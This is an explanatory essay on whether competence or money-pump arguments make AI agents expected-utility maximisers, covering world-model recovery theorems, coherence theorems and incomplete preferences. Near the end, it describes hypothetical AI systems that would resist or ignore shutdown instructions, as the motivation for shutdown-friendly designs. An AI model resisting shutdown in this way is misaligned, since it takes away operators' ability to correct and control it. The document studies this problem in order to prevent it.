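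A trader who learns the truth may still end up poorer than one who knew it from the start. Suppose one trader knows that the chance of heads is 0.65, and another begins by treating every bias as equally likely and conditionalizes on the tosses. The second trader's predictions get arbitrarily close to 0.65, but their early mistakes are expensive. If 65% of the tosses land heads, the first trader has about 8 times as much money after 100 tosses and about 84 times as much after 10,000. Blume and Easley found that, other things being equal, markets favour traders who conditionalize and whose priors include the truth, and that among these traders they favour the ones who had less to learn.

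The result can fail in incomplete markets, where traders can't bet on everything they disagree about. A trader with accurate beliefs may have no way to profit from other people's mistakes. False beliefs may also lead a trader to save more and end up richer than someone whose beliefs are accurate. Since most real markets are incomplete, survival in a market is fairly weak evidence that a trader's beliefs are accurate.

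### Succeeding at difficult tasks

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good enough at achieving a wide range of goals, we can work out the probabilities that govern its environment just by looking at its choices.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads from the current state to the next with fixed probabilities, called transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent's policy selects an action based on the goal and the history so far. A goal consists of one or more steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

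They assume only that the agent's regret is limited, not that the agent is consistent or has any beliefs. For every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve, where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

#### How the proof works

The proof uses goals that force the agent to make a bet. Suppose a robot can press a button that sometimes opens a door, and we want to know the probability that it does. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

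- raise its left arm, and then press the button 50 times, with the door opening at most *k* times
- raise its right arm, and then press the button 50 times, with the door opening more than *k* times

Raising an arm only commits the robot to one of these. We ask for its first action when *k* is 0, then when *k* is 1, and so on. The robot should raise its right arm when *k* is small and its left arm when *k* is large. The value at which it switches shows roughly how many times the door would open in 50 attempts.

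If the true probability is 0.5, the best possible chances of success around the middle are:

| *k* | Left arm (at most *k*) | Right arm (more than *k*) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 0.336 | 0.664 |
| 24 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 25 | 0.556 | 0.444 |

Suppose the robot's maximum failure rate is 0.04. When *k* is 24, its chance of success must be at least 0.96 × 0.556 = 0.534, so it can't raise its left arm. When *k* is 25, it can't raise its right arm. The robot must therefore switch arms when *k* reaches 25, and dividing 25 by 50 gives the correct probability of 0.5.

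Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the button and press it, and one for the result. With the first action, 50 attempts make a goal of depth 101. For a true transition probability P, the theorem guarantees an estimate with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

which for the robot is

√[2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (100 × 0.96)] ≈ 0.072

This guarantee is weaker than the exact answer in the table because the proof uses an inequality that holds for every probability and failure rate.

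The bound shrinks as the goals get longer, even for an agent that usually fails. If the robot achieved goals of depth 10,001 only a tenth as often as the best policy, the error would still be at most about 0.022. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If the door opened on only 1% of attempts, the bound at depth 101 would be 0.014, which is more than the probability itself. The robot could always bet that the door would not open in 50 attempts and would usually be right.

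#### Why a single step reveals nothing

Richens and colleagues prove separately that short goals are uninformative, because the formula's division by zero at *n* = 1 wouldn't show this by itself. An agent that only has to reach some state immediately after its first action needs to know only which action is most likely to get it there.

Suppose the robot has two buttons that are equally likely to open the door. Pressing either one is optimal whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time, so we can't infer the probability from the robot's choice. Longer goals are informative because they let us ask the robot to bet on how often something will happen.

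#### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their method on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Increasing the depth to 600 hardly improved the estimates for the least experienced agents, whose average error was still 0.155.

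Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none of them met the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still worked when the agents did well on average. These agents chose their actions by planning with a model of the environment that they had learned from experience, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it doesn't test whether agents built differently would also have a model.

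### The comparison with Savage

Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with Savage's. His theorem can also assign an agent beliefs about its environment, but these need not be related to what the agent has learned. They point out that we may be able to find beliefs and utilities that fit even an agent that acts at random, which requires no knowledge. Savage's theorem also requires a complete ranking of acts, while their method uses only the action the agent selects.

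They then consider an agent that is competent by its own standards, meaning that its policy achieves each goal nearly as often, *according to its own model of the environment*, as the best policy would. The same proof then recovers the agent's model instead of the actual transition probabilities. If the robot wrongly believes that the door opens 90% of the time, it will switch arms when *k* is about 45, and the method will return a probability of about 0.9.

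The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the accuracy comes entirely from the assumption about competence. Competence measured against the agent's own model is a form of consistency and reveals what the agent believes. To learn about the environment, we have to measure competence against the environment itself. A robot that satisfied all of Savage's axioms but expected the door to open 90% of the time would do badly on that measure. When *k* is 35, it would bet on more than 35 openings, and that bet wins only about 0.1% of the time if the true probability is 0.5.

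The competence assumption also takes the place of state-independent utility. Both ways of achieving the robot's goal count equally as success, and we assume that the robot pursues success. The husband who valued money more if his wife lived could bet on an outcome he thought unlikely. A robot that cared more about one outcome than the other might do the same, but its failure rate would be too high for the theorem to apply.

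The theorem may recover something other than a credence. Richens and colleagues note that it shows only that the policy contains information about the environment, not that the agent uses this information to plan. A program that looked up its actions in a long list could meet the assumption, but on most of the views we considered earlier, it would have no beliefs about the door.

### Average performance and hidden states

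The theorem assumes that the agent does well on every goal in a certain set, always chooses the same action in the same situation, and can see everything relevant. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes all three assumptions.

Suppose an agent must bet for or against an event and picks its side at random, with probabilities it sets itself. If the event's true probability is 0.75, the better side wins 75% of the time and the worse side 25%, so always picking the worse side would reduce the agent's success by two-thirds, a regret of about 67%. An agent with a regret of 4% on this bet therefore picks the worse side at most 6% of the time. If the true probability is 0.51, always picking the worse side reduces the agent's success by less than 4%, so we can't infer from a regret of 4% which side it favours.

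Nayebi applies this reasoning to either-or goals like the robot's, using the average regret over all of them. For example, the average error in the estimated transition probabilities is at most about

1.73/√*m* + 1.5 × (average regret)

where *m* is the number of attempts in each goal, apart from a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*. In this bound, longer goals reduce the first part of the error but not the second. An agent with an average regret of 4% might therefore have an average error of up to about 0.06 however long its goals are.

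Hidden states also make the probabilities harder to recover. If the robot can't see whether someone has locked the door, its chance of success depends on what it has observed so far, and different hidden facts may lead to the same best choices. Nayebi proves that in this case, simple bets on what the agent will observe are not enough to recover the probabilities, even if the agent always bets perfectly. For example, it will bet that the door will open whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9.

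The solution is to offer the agent a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat this with different lotteries. This resembles the way we used coin tosses to measure the walker's probability of rain. With *K* evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4*K*²)

With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, this is 0.0225, or a typical error of about 0.15. Unlike in Savage's method, we calculate regret from how often the agent's choices would actually succeed.

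Nayebi also shows that competent agents sometimes need memory. Suppose the robot sees the same closed door in two situations, but in one it has already watched someone lock the door. If the door has a 25% chance of opening in that situation and 75% in the other, the robot should bet differently in each. A robot without memory would have to bet the same way both times, and its average regret over the two situations would be at least one-third.

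These results apply only to distinctions that affect the agent's success. If no task depends on whether the door is locked, the robot can perform perfectly without tracking this. As Nayebi puts it, different tests "select different structure". Even perfect transition probabilities don't answer every question about the environment. They give the chance that the door will open if the robot presses the button, but not whether it would have opened on a particular occasion when the robot did something else.

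Competence is better evidence of accuracy than consistency is, because an observer can measure competence directly. But it is evidence only about the beliefs that the agent's tasks depend on. An agent that is excellent at opening doors could still assign a probability of 0.9 to rain tomorrow in the middle of a drought.

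## Whether avoiding exploitation makes AI agents expected-utility maximisers

An observer can measure an AI agent's competence only once someone has built the agent. An older argument tries to predict how capable AI systems will choose before they exist. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published a version in 2007 and 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it from two premises:

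- Each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence) has a money pump behind it. If an agent violates the axiom, someone can offer it a series of trades that ends in a guaranteed loss.
- Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. Developers will put great effort into making it competent, and exploitable agents are less competent.

If both premises are true, advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms, so it will behave as if it maximises expected utility. The argument leaves open whether that conclusion would help anyone predict what the AI does.

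### What the theorems establish

People who defend this argument often cite "coherence theorems", which they describe as proofs that an agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems usually cited and argued that none of them proves this claim.

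| Theorem | Assumptions | Conclusion | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | Not mentioned |
| Savage | Preferences over acts satisfy P1 to P7 | The agent ranks acts by expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences | Not mentioned |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions are complete and transitive, and satisfy averaging, impartiality and continuity | The agent ranks propositions by desirability | Not mentioned |
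| Cox | Degrees of belief obey certain rules of consistency | They match probabilities after a change of scale | Not mentioned |
| Dutch book | The agent has a fixed price for each bet | Its prices obey the laws of probability, or a Dutch book exists | Covers prices for bets, but not preferences in general |
| Complete class | Each policy has a numerical utility in each state | Undominated policies maximise expected utility for some probabilities | Covers dominated policies, but takes complete and transitive preferences for granted |

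The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what the argument needs.

### The complete class theorem

Here a policy selects an act for each thing the agent might observe. Suppose the walker from the umbrella example hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. As before, taking the umbrella has utility 5, and leaving it has utility 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. There are four policies:

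| Policy | Average utility if it rains | Average utility if it stays dry | Probabilities of rain for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.8 or more |
| Take it if the forecast is rain | 4 | 9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Never take it | 0 | 10 | 0.2 or less |
| Take it if the forecast is dry | 1 | 6 | None |

The last policy is dominated, because following the forecast does better in both kinds of weather. It is also the only policy that is not optimal for any probability of rain. The theorem generalises this pattern. When there are finitely many states and policies, and the agent can choose between policies at random, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some prior that gives every state a positive probability.

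If a policy maximises expected utility for a prior that gives every state positive probability, no other policy dominates it, because a policy that did better in some state and worse in none would have a higher expected utility.

For the other direction, we can plot each policy's utility in the rain on the horizontal axis and its utility in dry weather on the vertical axis. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives a point on the line between them, so the policies and their mixtures fill a solid shape. The undominated ones lie along its upper right edge. At any point on that edge, we can draw a downward-sloping line that touches the shape without cutting into it. Its slope gives the ratio of the two probabilities. At (4, 9), for example, a line with a slope of −1 fits, which corresponds to a probability of 1/2 for rain.

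The theorem guarantees only that some prior fits the policy, and that prior may be badly wrong. Never taking the umbrella is an undominated policy, and it maximises expected utility if the probability of rain is 0.1. If it rains on 90% of days, someone who follows this policy will get an average utility of 1, whereas always taking the umbrella would give them 5.

The proof also needs a single number for each policy in each state. An agent with a preferential gap has no such numbers, so we can't place its policies on the graph or draw the line. An argument that avoiding dominated strategies leads to expected-utility maximisation therefore has to establish completeness some other way.

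### Is Thornley's target too narrow?

Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" so strictly that none could exist. An English summary of a theorem always leaves out some of its assumptions, and some theorems do connect avoiding losses with consistent preferences.

In one simple example, an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and the price is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to move. Suppose no round trip makes a profit for the person collecting the payments. If the agent would pay $3 to move from X to Y and $2 to move from Y to Z, it must then demand at least $5 to move from Z back to X. Otherwise, it would lose money and end up where it started.

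*A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024) uses another setting, in which each action completely determines what happens next and the agent cares only about the state of the world at some final time. In this setting, a robot that can reach exits X and Y from either of two rooms, but always goes to X from one room and to Y from the other, can't be maximising any utility function that ranks one exit above the other.

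These are theorems about consistency, so the claim that there are no coherence theorems is true only in Thornley's sense. But the reply doesn't show that AI agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation, because the example with prices gets completeness by assuming that the agent has a price for every move. Thornley's critics largely accepted this, and some had already pointed out that an agent can avoid losses without having any preferences.

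### Money pumps for cyclic preferences

The best-known money pump exploits an agent whose preferences form a cycle. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes an academic in 1955 who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. The dean offers the full professorship, then charges $20 for each switch to a contract the academic prefers. After three switches, the academic has the original contract and is $60 poorer.

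An academic who knew what was coming could avoid this by switching to the assistant professorship and then stopping. Gustafsson therefore gives a version that also works against agents who plan ahead. The academic holds the full professorship, and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as the academic accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep the full professorship.
2. Switch to the associate professorship for free.
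3. Switch to the assistant professorship for free.

The academic would accept the third offer. Refusing the second would therefore mean becoming an assistant professor, so the academic would accept the second offer too. The first offer is then a choice between paying $20 to be a full professor and becoming an associate professor, and the academic pays. The academic could have remained a full professor without paying by refusing all three offers.

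At every step, the academic's preferences require the choice that leads to the loss. This is a strong argument against cyclic preferences, but transitivity requires more than the absence of cycles. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so the first premise depends heavily on whether there is a money pump for completeness.

### A money pump for completeness

Suppose an AI agent manages a museum's collection and has no preference between a painting (A) and a violin (B). This could be indifference or a preferential gap. If the agent is indifferent, adding $100 to either option will make it prefer that option. If it has a preferential gap, it will prefer A to A−, the painting with $100 less in the museum's budget, but still have no preference between A− and B.

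Philosophers have long used small improvements like this to argue that people's preferences are incomplete. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call such preferences "ubiquitous in ordinary life" and argue for extending decision theory to cover them. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, say that such cases need not create a problem for rational choice, and suggest that one arises only if the preferences are complete. If the museum's agent were indifferent between the violin and each version of the painting, transitivity would make it indifferent to losing $100.

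In the money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, a dealer first offers to swap the painting for the violin. The agent has no preference, so it may accept. The dealer then offers to return the painting in exchange for the violin and $100 from the museum. The agent again has no preference, so it may accept and end up with A− when it could have kept A.

Unlike the academic, the museum's agent could have refused either trade without acting against its preferences. Thornley answers that such an agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the painting (A) for the violin (B), the agent would refuse A−, because it prefers A to A−. It would keep the violin, which it doesn't consider worse than the painting.

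Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to face a later choice between B and C. If it prefers A to B, the policy rules out B and the agent must take C. This would go against its preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer A to both B and C, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken A.

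### Gustafsson's stronger version

Gustafsson has a money pump meant to force the agent into choices that let it be exploited. The museum's agent starts with the painting, and the dealer makes up to four offers, stopping when the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The painting, minus $100 |
| 2 | The painting, minus $200 |
| 3 | The violin |
| 4 | The violin, minus $100 |

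If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the painting and pays nothing. Gustafsson assumes that the agent is cautious, meaning that it won't pass up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything it prefers.

At the fourth offer, the agent might choose either the painting or the violin minus $100. Refusing the third offer would therefore risk paying $100 for a violin it could have had for free, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the violin, so it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it is then effectively choosing between the painting minus $200 and the violin, and it might choose either because it has no preference between them. Refusing the first offer therefore risks paying $200 for the painting instead of $100, so the cautious agent accepts the first offer and pays the $100.

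Thornley's policy would prevent this. An agent that had refused to pay $100 for the painting would never later pay $200 for it, so refusing the first offer would carry no risk. Gustafsson excludes such policies with a principle called Decision-Tree Separability, under which the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still get, not on what it has already turned down.

Separability is a plausible principle for agents with cyclic preferences. The academic could avoid the loss by resolving to refuse every offer, but would then have to turn down a contract they preferred at the time. An agent with a preferential gap never has to turn down an option it prefers, because it uses its past choices only to decide between options when it has no preference. Gustafsson is investigating whether separability is a requirement of rationality. Even if it is, the argument about AI also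 needs the prediction that capable systems will obey it, and there is no obvious reason why being capable would lead them to. A system that keeps a record of the offers it has refused could easily follow Thornley's policy and would lose nothing.

Bales gives Thornley's objection less weight because we only want to predict how an AI will behave. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds if preferences are dispositions to choose, but doesn't develop the point. An agent that has to choose will always choose something, but its choices can still reveal a preferential gap. An agent that is indifferent between a violin and a painting will always take whichever comes with an extra $100, while an agent with a gap between them may sometimes choose the violin and sometimes the painting, whether or not one comes with the $100. Treating preferences as dispositions to choose therefore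 doesn't establish completeness by itself.

### Would such agents complete their own preferences?

A simpler way to avoid the dealer's trap is to refuse every trade that isn't a clear improvement, but the agent will then miss some gains. If the dealer was going to offer the violin for the painting and then the painting plus $100 for the violin, the agent would refuse the first swap and never receive the second offer.

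*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such losses give agents a reason to complete their preferences. In its example, John and David share a pizza, and each can veto any change of topping. Together they act like a single agent that prefers one topping to another only if both of them do.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David's utility | 1 | 3 | 2 |

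John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They might both gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of these vetoes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they will have mushroom and be offered anchovy, and an 80% chance that they will have anchovy and be offered pepperoni.

| Agreement | Chances of mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
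|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 20%, 80%, 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0%, 20%, 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with a chance of 1/4 | 0%, 80%, 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

David would reject the second agreement, but the third is better for both of them. It leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces all the mushroom with pepperoni. Whatever the result of the random draw, a utility function fits the preferences they then act on. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments like this until they are utility maximisers.

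They list several problems with their own argument. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no agreement that appeals to both. Oddly, the two also think ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. This could make sense if a designer or a training process, rather than the agent, chooses the preferences in advance.

Even then, completing the preferences doesn't always help. Suppose a short-sighted agent will choose between A and B. If it chooses one, it may later be offered an improved version of the other. If the two offers are equally likely and only one will come, the agent has a 50% chance of missing the improvement whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or tosses a coin.

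An agent that plans ahead can also get many of these gains while its preferences stay incomplete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) proposes a rule under which the agent first sets aside any plan that is worse than another still available, then avoids any that were worse than a plan it could have chosen earlier. It proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when the agent is uncertain what will happen.

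But planning ahead makes the agent look more like an expected-utility maximiser. The geometric argument behind the complete class theorem applies here too, with John and David in place of rainy and dry weather. If no plan or mixture of plans is better than the chosen plan for one of them without being worse for the other, the chosen plan maximises some weighted average of their utilities. For instance, the third agreement maximises one-third of John's utility plus two-thirds of David's.

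An expected-utility maximiser would have to use the same weights in every decision, while John and David could use different weights for the next set of offers. So how far an agent can differ from an expected-utility maximiser depends on how much of its future it can plan for at once. If it could foresee every offer it would ever receive, a single plan would cover its whole life, and its behaviour would fit a single utility function.

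*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* accepts that an agent's later choices may look as if they came from a complete ranking, but denies that the agent's preferences have changed. Its example is a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, although it could just as well have gone to the water. The paper also proves that when an agent faces options it had never considered, there is a limit on how closely its choices can resemble those of an agent with complete preferences, however many decisions it makes. Since no real agent can plan for everything, avoiding losses doesn't seem to guarantee complete preferences in practice.

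### Continuity

The first premise has a clearer gap, because nobody has found a money pump against agents that violate continuity. The closest is an argument that Bales takes from Gustafsson. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers B for certain to any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. If it also prefers A minus one penny to B, it must prefer A minus one penny to every such gamble. So it will pay a penny to avoid any chance of C, whether 10% or one in a trillion.

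The trade looks strange, but it works like insurance. The penny was well spent if the gamble would have given the agent C, and in every other case the agent is a penny worse off. This isn't a sure loss, because the agent was never certain to get A for free.

Bales gives an example of a capable AI that might behave this way. If it cares about human wellbeing and considers suffering worse in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would then accept a fixed loss to reduce the chance of that outcome, however small the reduction.

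An adversary might try to exploit such a system by promising it an infinite benefit in return for £100. But the AI might well refuse, because it would have to consider whether the adversary was lying and whether some other use of the £100 would give it a better chance of an infinite benefit.

Bales considers several ways to repair the argument. We could assume that AI will avoid giving up a fixed amount for tiny reductions in risk, but there is little reason to expect this. We could treat continuity as a simplifying assumption in a model of AI, and accept that the model may be wrong in some cases. Or we could drop continuity, since some formal models cover agents that violate it, and even agents that violate both continuity and completeness. The last option is the most faithful to the original argument, but it leads to a weaker conclusion than expected-utility maximisation.

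### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, a capable AI might still violate some of them, as successful organisations do. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are cyclic, although each member's may be consistent. Companies face strong competition and still use majority votes, so either the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

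Bales also mentions evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions, so it has more preferences to keep consistent. These comparisons are loose, and Bales doesn't treat them as decisive, but they make it less obvious that greater capability leads to greater consistency.

#### Who would offer the trades?

As with a Dutch book, an agent open to a money pump loses nothing if nobody offers the trades. To exploit the museum's agent, a dealer would have to know its preferences, own a suitable violin and want to make the trades. A series of accidental events could cause the same loss, but that is a reason to fix only the inconsistencies they are likely to expose.

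Satisfying the axioms also does little to protect an AI from people who want to exploit it. Fraudsters mostly rely on false information, and skilled investors profit from knowing more than others. An AI could satisfy every axiom and still pay a fortune for a forged painting. Its developers might protect it better by teaching it to recognise forgeries.

#### The cost of consistency

Consistency also takes computing power. If an agent distinguishes states by 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰⁰ states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to consider one at a time. Even an agent that only has to choose *as if* it had done the calculation needs some way of arriving at the right choices. Bales doesn't think this is decisive, since an agent could use a simpler description of the world or approximate the best choice. Both options have drawbacks, though, and an approximation may leave inconsistencies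 for others to exploit.

Logical induction sets a more modest standard for agents with limited computing power. It assigns something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that it treats each statement as a stock whose price changes from day to day. The prices must prevent unlimited profits by any trader who risks a limited amount and whose calculations stay within a certain limit.

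Unlike the Dutch book standard, logical induction allows a price between 0 and 1 for an unproved conjecture, as long as traders with limited computing power can't keep profiting from the agent's prices. If an advanced AI only has to avoid exploitation by rivals with similar limits, it need not be fully coherent at any particular time.

An AI that designs its own successor might have a reason not to give it transitive preferences. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences would have to lack at least one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C. It would then pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would consider a change for the worse.

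#### What training removes

Training an AI system on particular tasks puts direct pressure only on the behaviour those tasks bring out. If the museum's agent loses money to dealers during training, it may learn to avoid the trades that caused the losses. It may learn a general rule that also protects it elsewhere, or it could learn to be careful only with paintings and violins and remain exploitable when it trades in rare minerals.

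Bales therefore suggests the weaker premise that training and competition will push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also treats the arguments as evidence of a force. A force is much easier to defend than a guarantee, but its strength is an empirical question, and money-pump arguments don't establish how strong it is. It is doubtful that there is much of a force towards complete preferences, since Thornley's policy lets an agent avoid the losses and keep its preferential gaps.

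### Designs that violate the axioms on purpose

Some researchers want to build AI systems that violate the axioms, because they think this would make the systems easier to shut down. Suppose a trading system will earn $50 if its operators shut it down tonight and $80 if they shut it down tomorrow. If its preferences are complete, it will usually prefer one of these outcomes, and so have a reason to prevent or cause tonight's shutdown. If it is exactly indifferent, earning one more dollar tomorrow would give it a reason to keep running.

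Thornley proposes training systems to have preferential gaps between outcomes with different shutdown times. The trading system would still prefer $80 to $50 if the shutdown time were the same, so it could do useful work. But it would have no preference between a shutdown tonight and one tomorrow, and adding a few dollars to either option wouldn't change this.

The proposal works only if the gaps in an agent's preferences last, so it matters whether agents tend to fill them. A system that plans far ahead might also choose a plan with particular chances of early and late shutdown, and then act as though those chances were settled. It might be less willing to cooperate if its operators changed their minds.

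Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that safe AI also has to allow for gaps in *human* preferences. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow, and a system that assumes complete preferences will treat the reversal as a mistake. This matters because, in their models, an AI always leaves the final decision to a fully rational human, but may leave it to a human who makes mistakes only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what that human wants.

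Benavoli and colleagues address the shutdown problem by giving up continuity. They show that if an AI adds the value of obeying a shutdown instruction to the value of its task, it can't be both useful and reliably willing to shut down. If, say, obeying is worth 100 and finishing the task is worth 150, it will ignore the instruction. They instead give the instruction absolute priority. When the operator says "shut down", no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying, and when the operator says "don't shut down", the priority reverses.

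The agent that would pay a penny to avoid any risk has the same kind of preference. If one act were even slightly less likely to disobey an instruction than another, the AI would choose it, no matter how much less useful it was. In practice, almost any two acts might differ in this way, so designers would probably need to make the AI ignore very small differences for it to do much useful work.

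## What follows from representing an AI agent as an expected-utility maximiser

If an AI agent satisfies all of the axioms, we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Bales points out that this representation is useful only if it helps us predict what the agent will do.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that the representation tells us nothing by itself. For any policy at all, Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, defines the utility of taking action *a* after history *h* (everything that has happened so far) as

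U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities of its actions. The agent gets 1 for each action by following its policy, and any other behaviour would get a lower total. Suppose a robot's policy is to lie on the floor and twitch left, then right, then left. Following it scores 3, the highest possible total. If the robot had started by twitching right, it could have scored at most 2. The robot therefore maximises this utility function.

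This construction also makes the robot's beliefs irrelevant. The robot scores 1 for each twitch whatever happens around it, so its policy maximises expected utility under every probability function. We could represent it equally well as certain of rain or certain of dry weather.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exclude Allais's preferences, but most of them, as Shah explains, are about lotteries. If chance plays no part and we see only which history an agent brings about, the axioms require only a transitive ranking of histories. We can always rank the actual history first, so the agent's behaviour can be represented as maximising expected utility.

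We can use the same method to rationalise behaviour that looks like the result of a money pump. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It ends up where it started, $150 poorer. But suppose the agent values being in San Jose on the first day, Berkeley on the second and San Francisco on the third at $100 each, and being anywhere else on those days at nothing. The round trip is then worth $300 − $150 = $150 to the agent, while staying in San Francisco would be worth only $100. Grace notes that tourists who pay to visit Paris and then pay to come home have not been tricked either.

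### What counts as an outcome

Shah's construction works because it can treat any two situations as different outcomes. Philosophers had already met this problem with human preferences. In John Broome's example, a man prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look cyclic. The man explains that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If so, staying at home is a different outcome depending on which trip he turned down, and his preferences are not cyclic.

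Broome argued in "Can a Humean Be Moderate?" (1993) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Avoiding cowardice might be a reason for a preference, but the exact order of a robot's twitches presumably isn't. Susan Hurley similarly argued in *Natural Reasons* (1989) that consistency has no content without independent limits on what people can value.

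Such limits would answer Shah's objection, but they would require us to judge what an agent should want, and the axioms were attractive partly because they avoided such judgments. Even if Broome's rule is right about rational people, an AI system might respond to differences that no reasonable person would care about.

Savage's framework also requires every outcome to be possible in every state, so an outcome can't include the history that led to it. People's usual choices among Ellsberg's four bets violate the axioms only because all four bets have the same outcomes, $100 and $0. To apply Savage's theorem to the robot, we would first have to list outcomes that could occur in every state, such as its location and battery charge. Its choices between acts with those outcomes might then violate an axiom.

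*A simple toy coherence theorem* could exclude the robot that chose different exits from different rooms only because it assumed that utility depends solely on the final state. If utility can also depend on what happens along the way, every policy is again optimal for some utility function. Consistency therefore rules out the most behaviour for agents trying to influence something far in the future.

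The argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2019) also starts from preferences about particular things, such as pizza toppings. There are six ways to rank three toppings without ties, and an agent with any of these rankings will avoid paying for a series of trades that returns it to the topping it started with. Consistency constrains "whatever preferences are there" but doesn't determine which topping is best.

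The constraint matters in practice when we know that an agent cares about some resource. Suppose an AI system manages a hospital's budget and wants to save as many lives as possible. It pays $200,000 for a treatment that saves one life, and turns down several others that would each save a life for $50,000. The same money could have saved four lives. A utility function that favours the expensive treatment for its own sake would fit these choices, but then saving lives would not be the system's only aim.

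Ngo doubts that we can find a general rule for limiting what counts as an outcome. No theorem requires utility to depend only on the state of the world at a single time, and many reasonable goals depend on more than that. Someone might want at least one person to read their book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot of the world would show whether they had succeeded, because the records of earlier readers might be lost or forged. A musician might want to play a whole song, and would not be satisfied to play the last note and falsely remember the rest.

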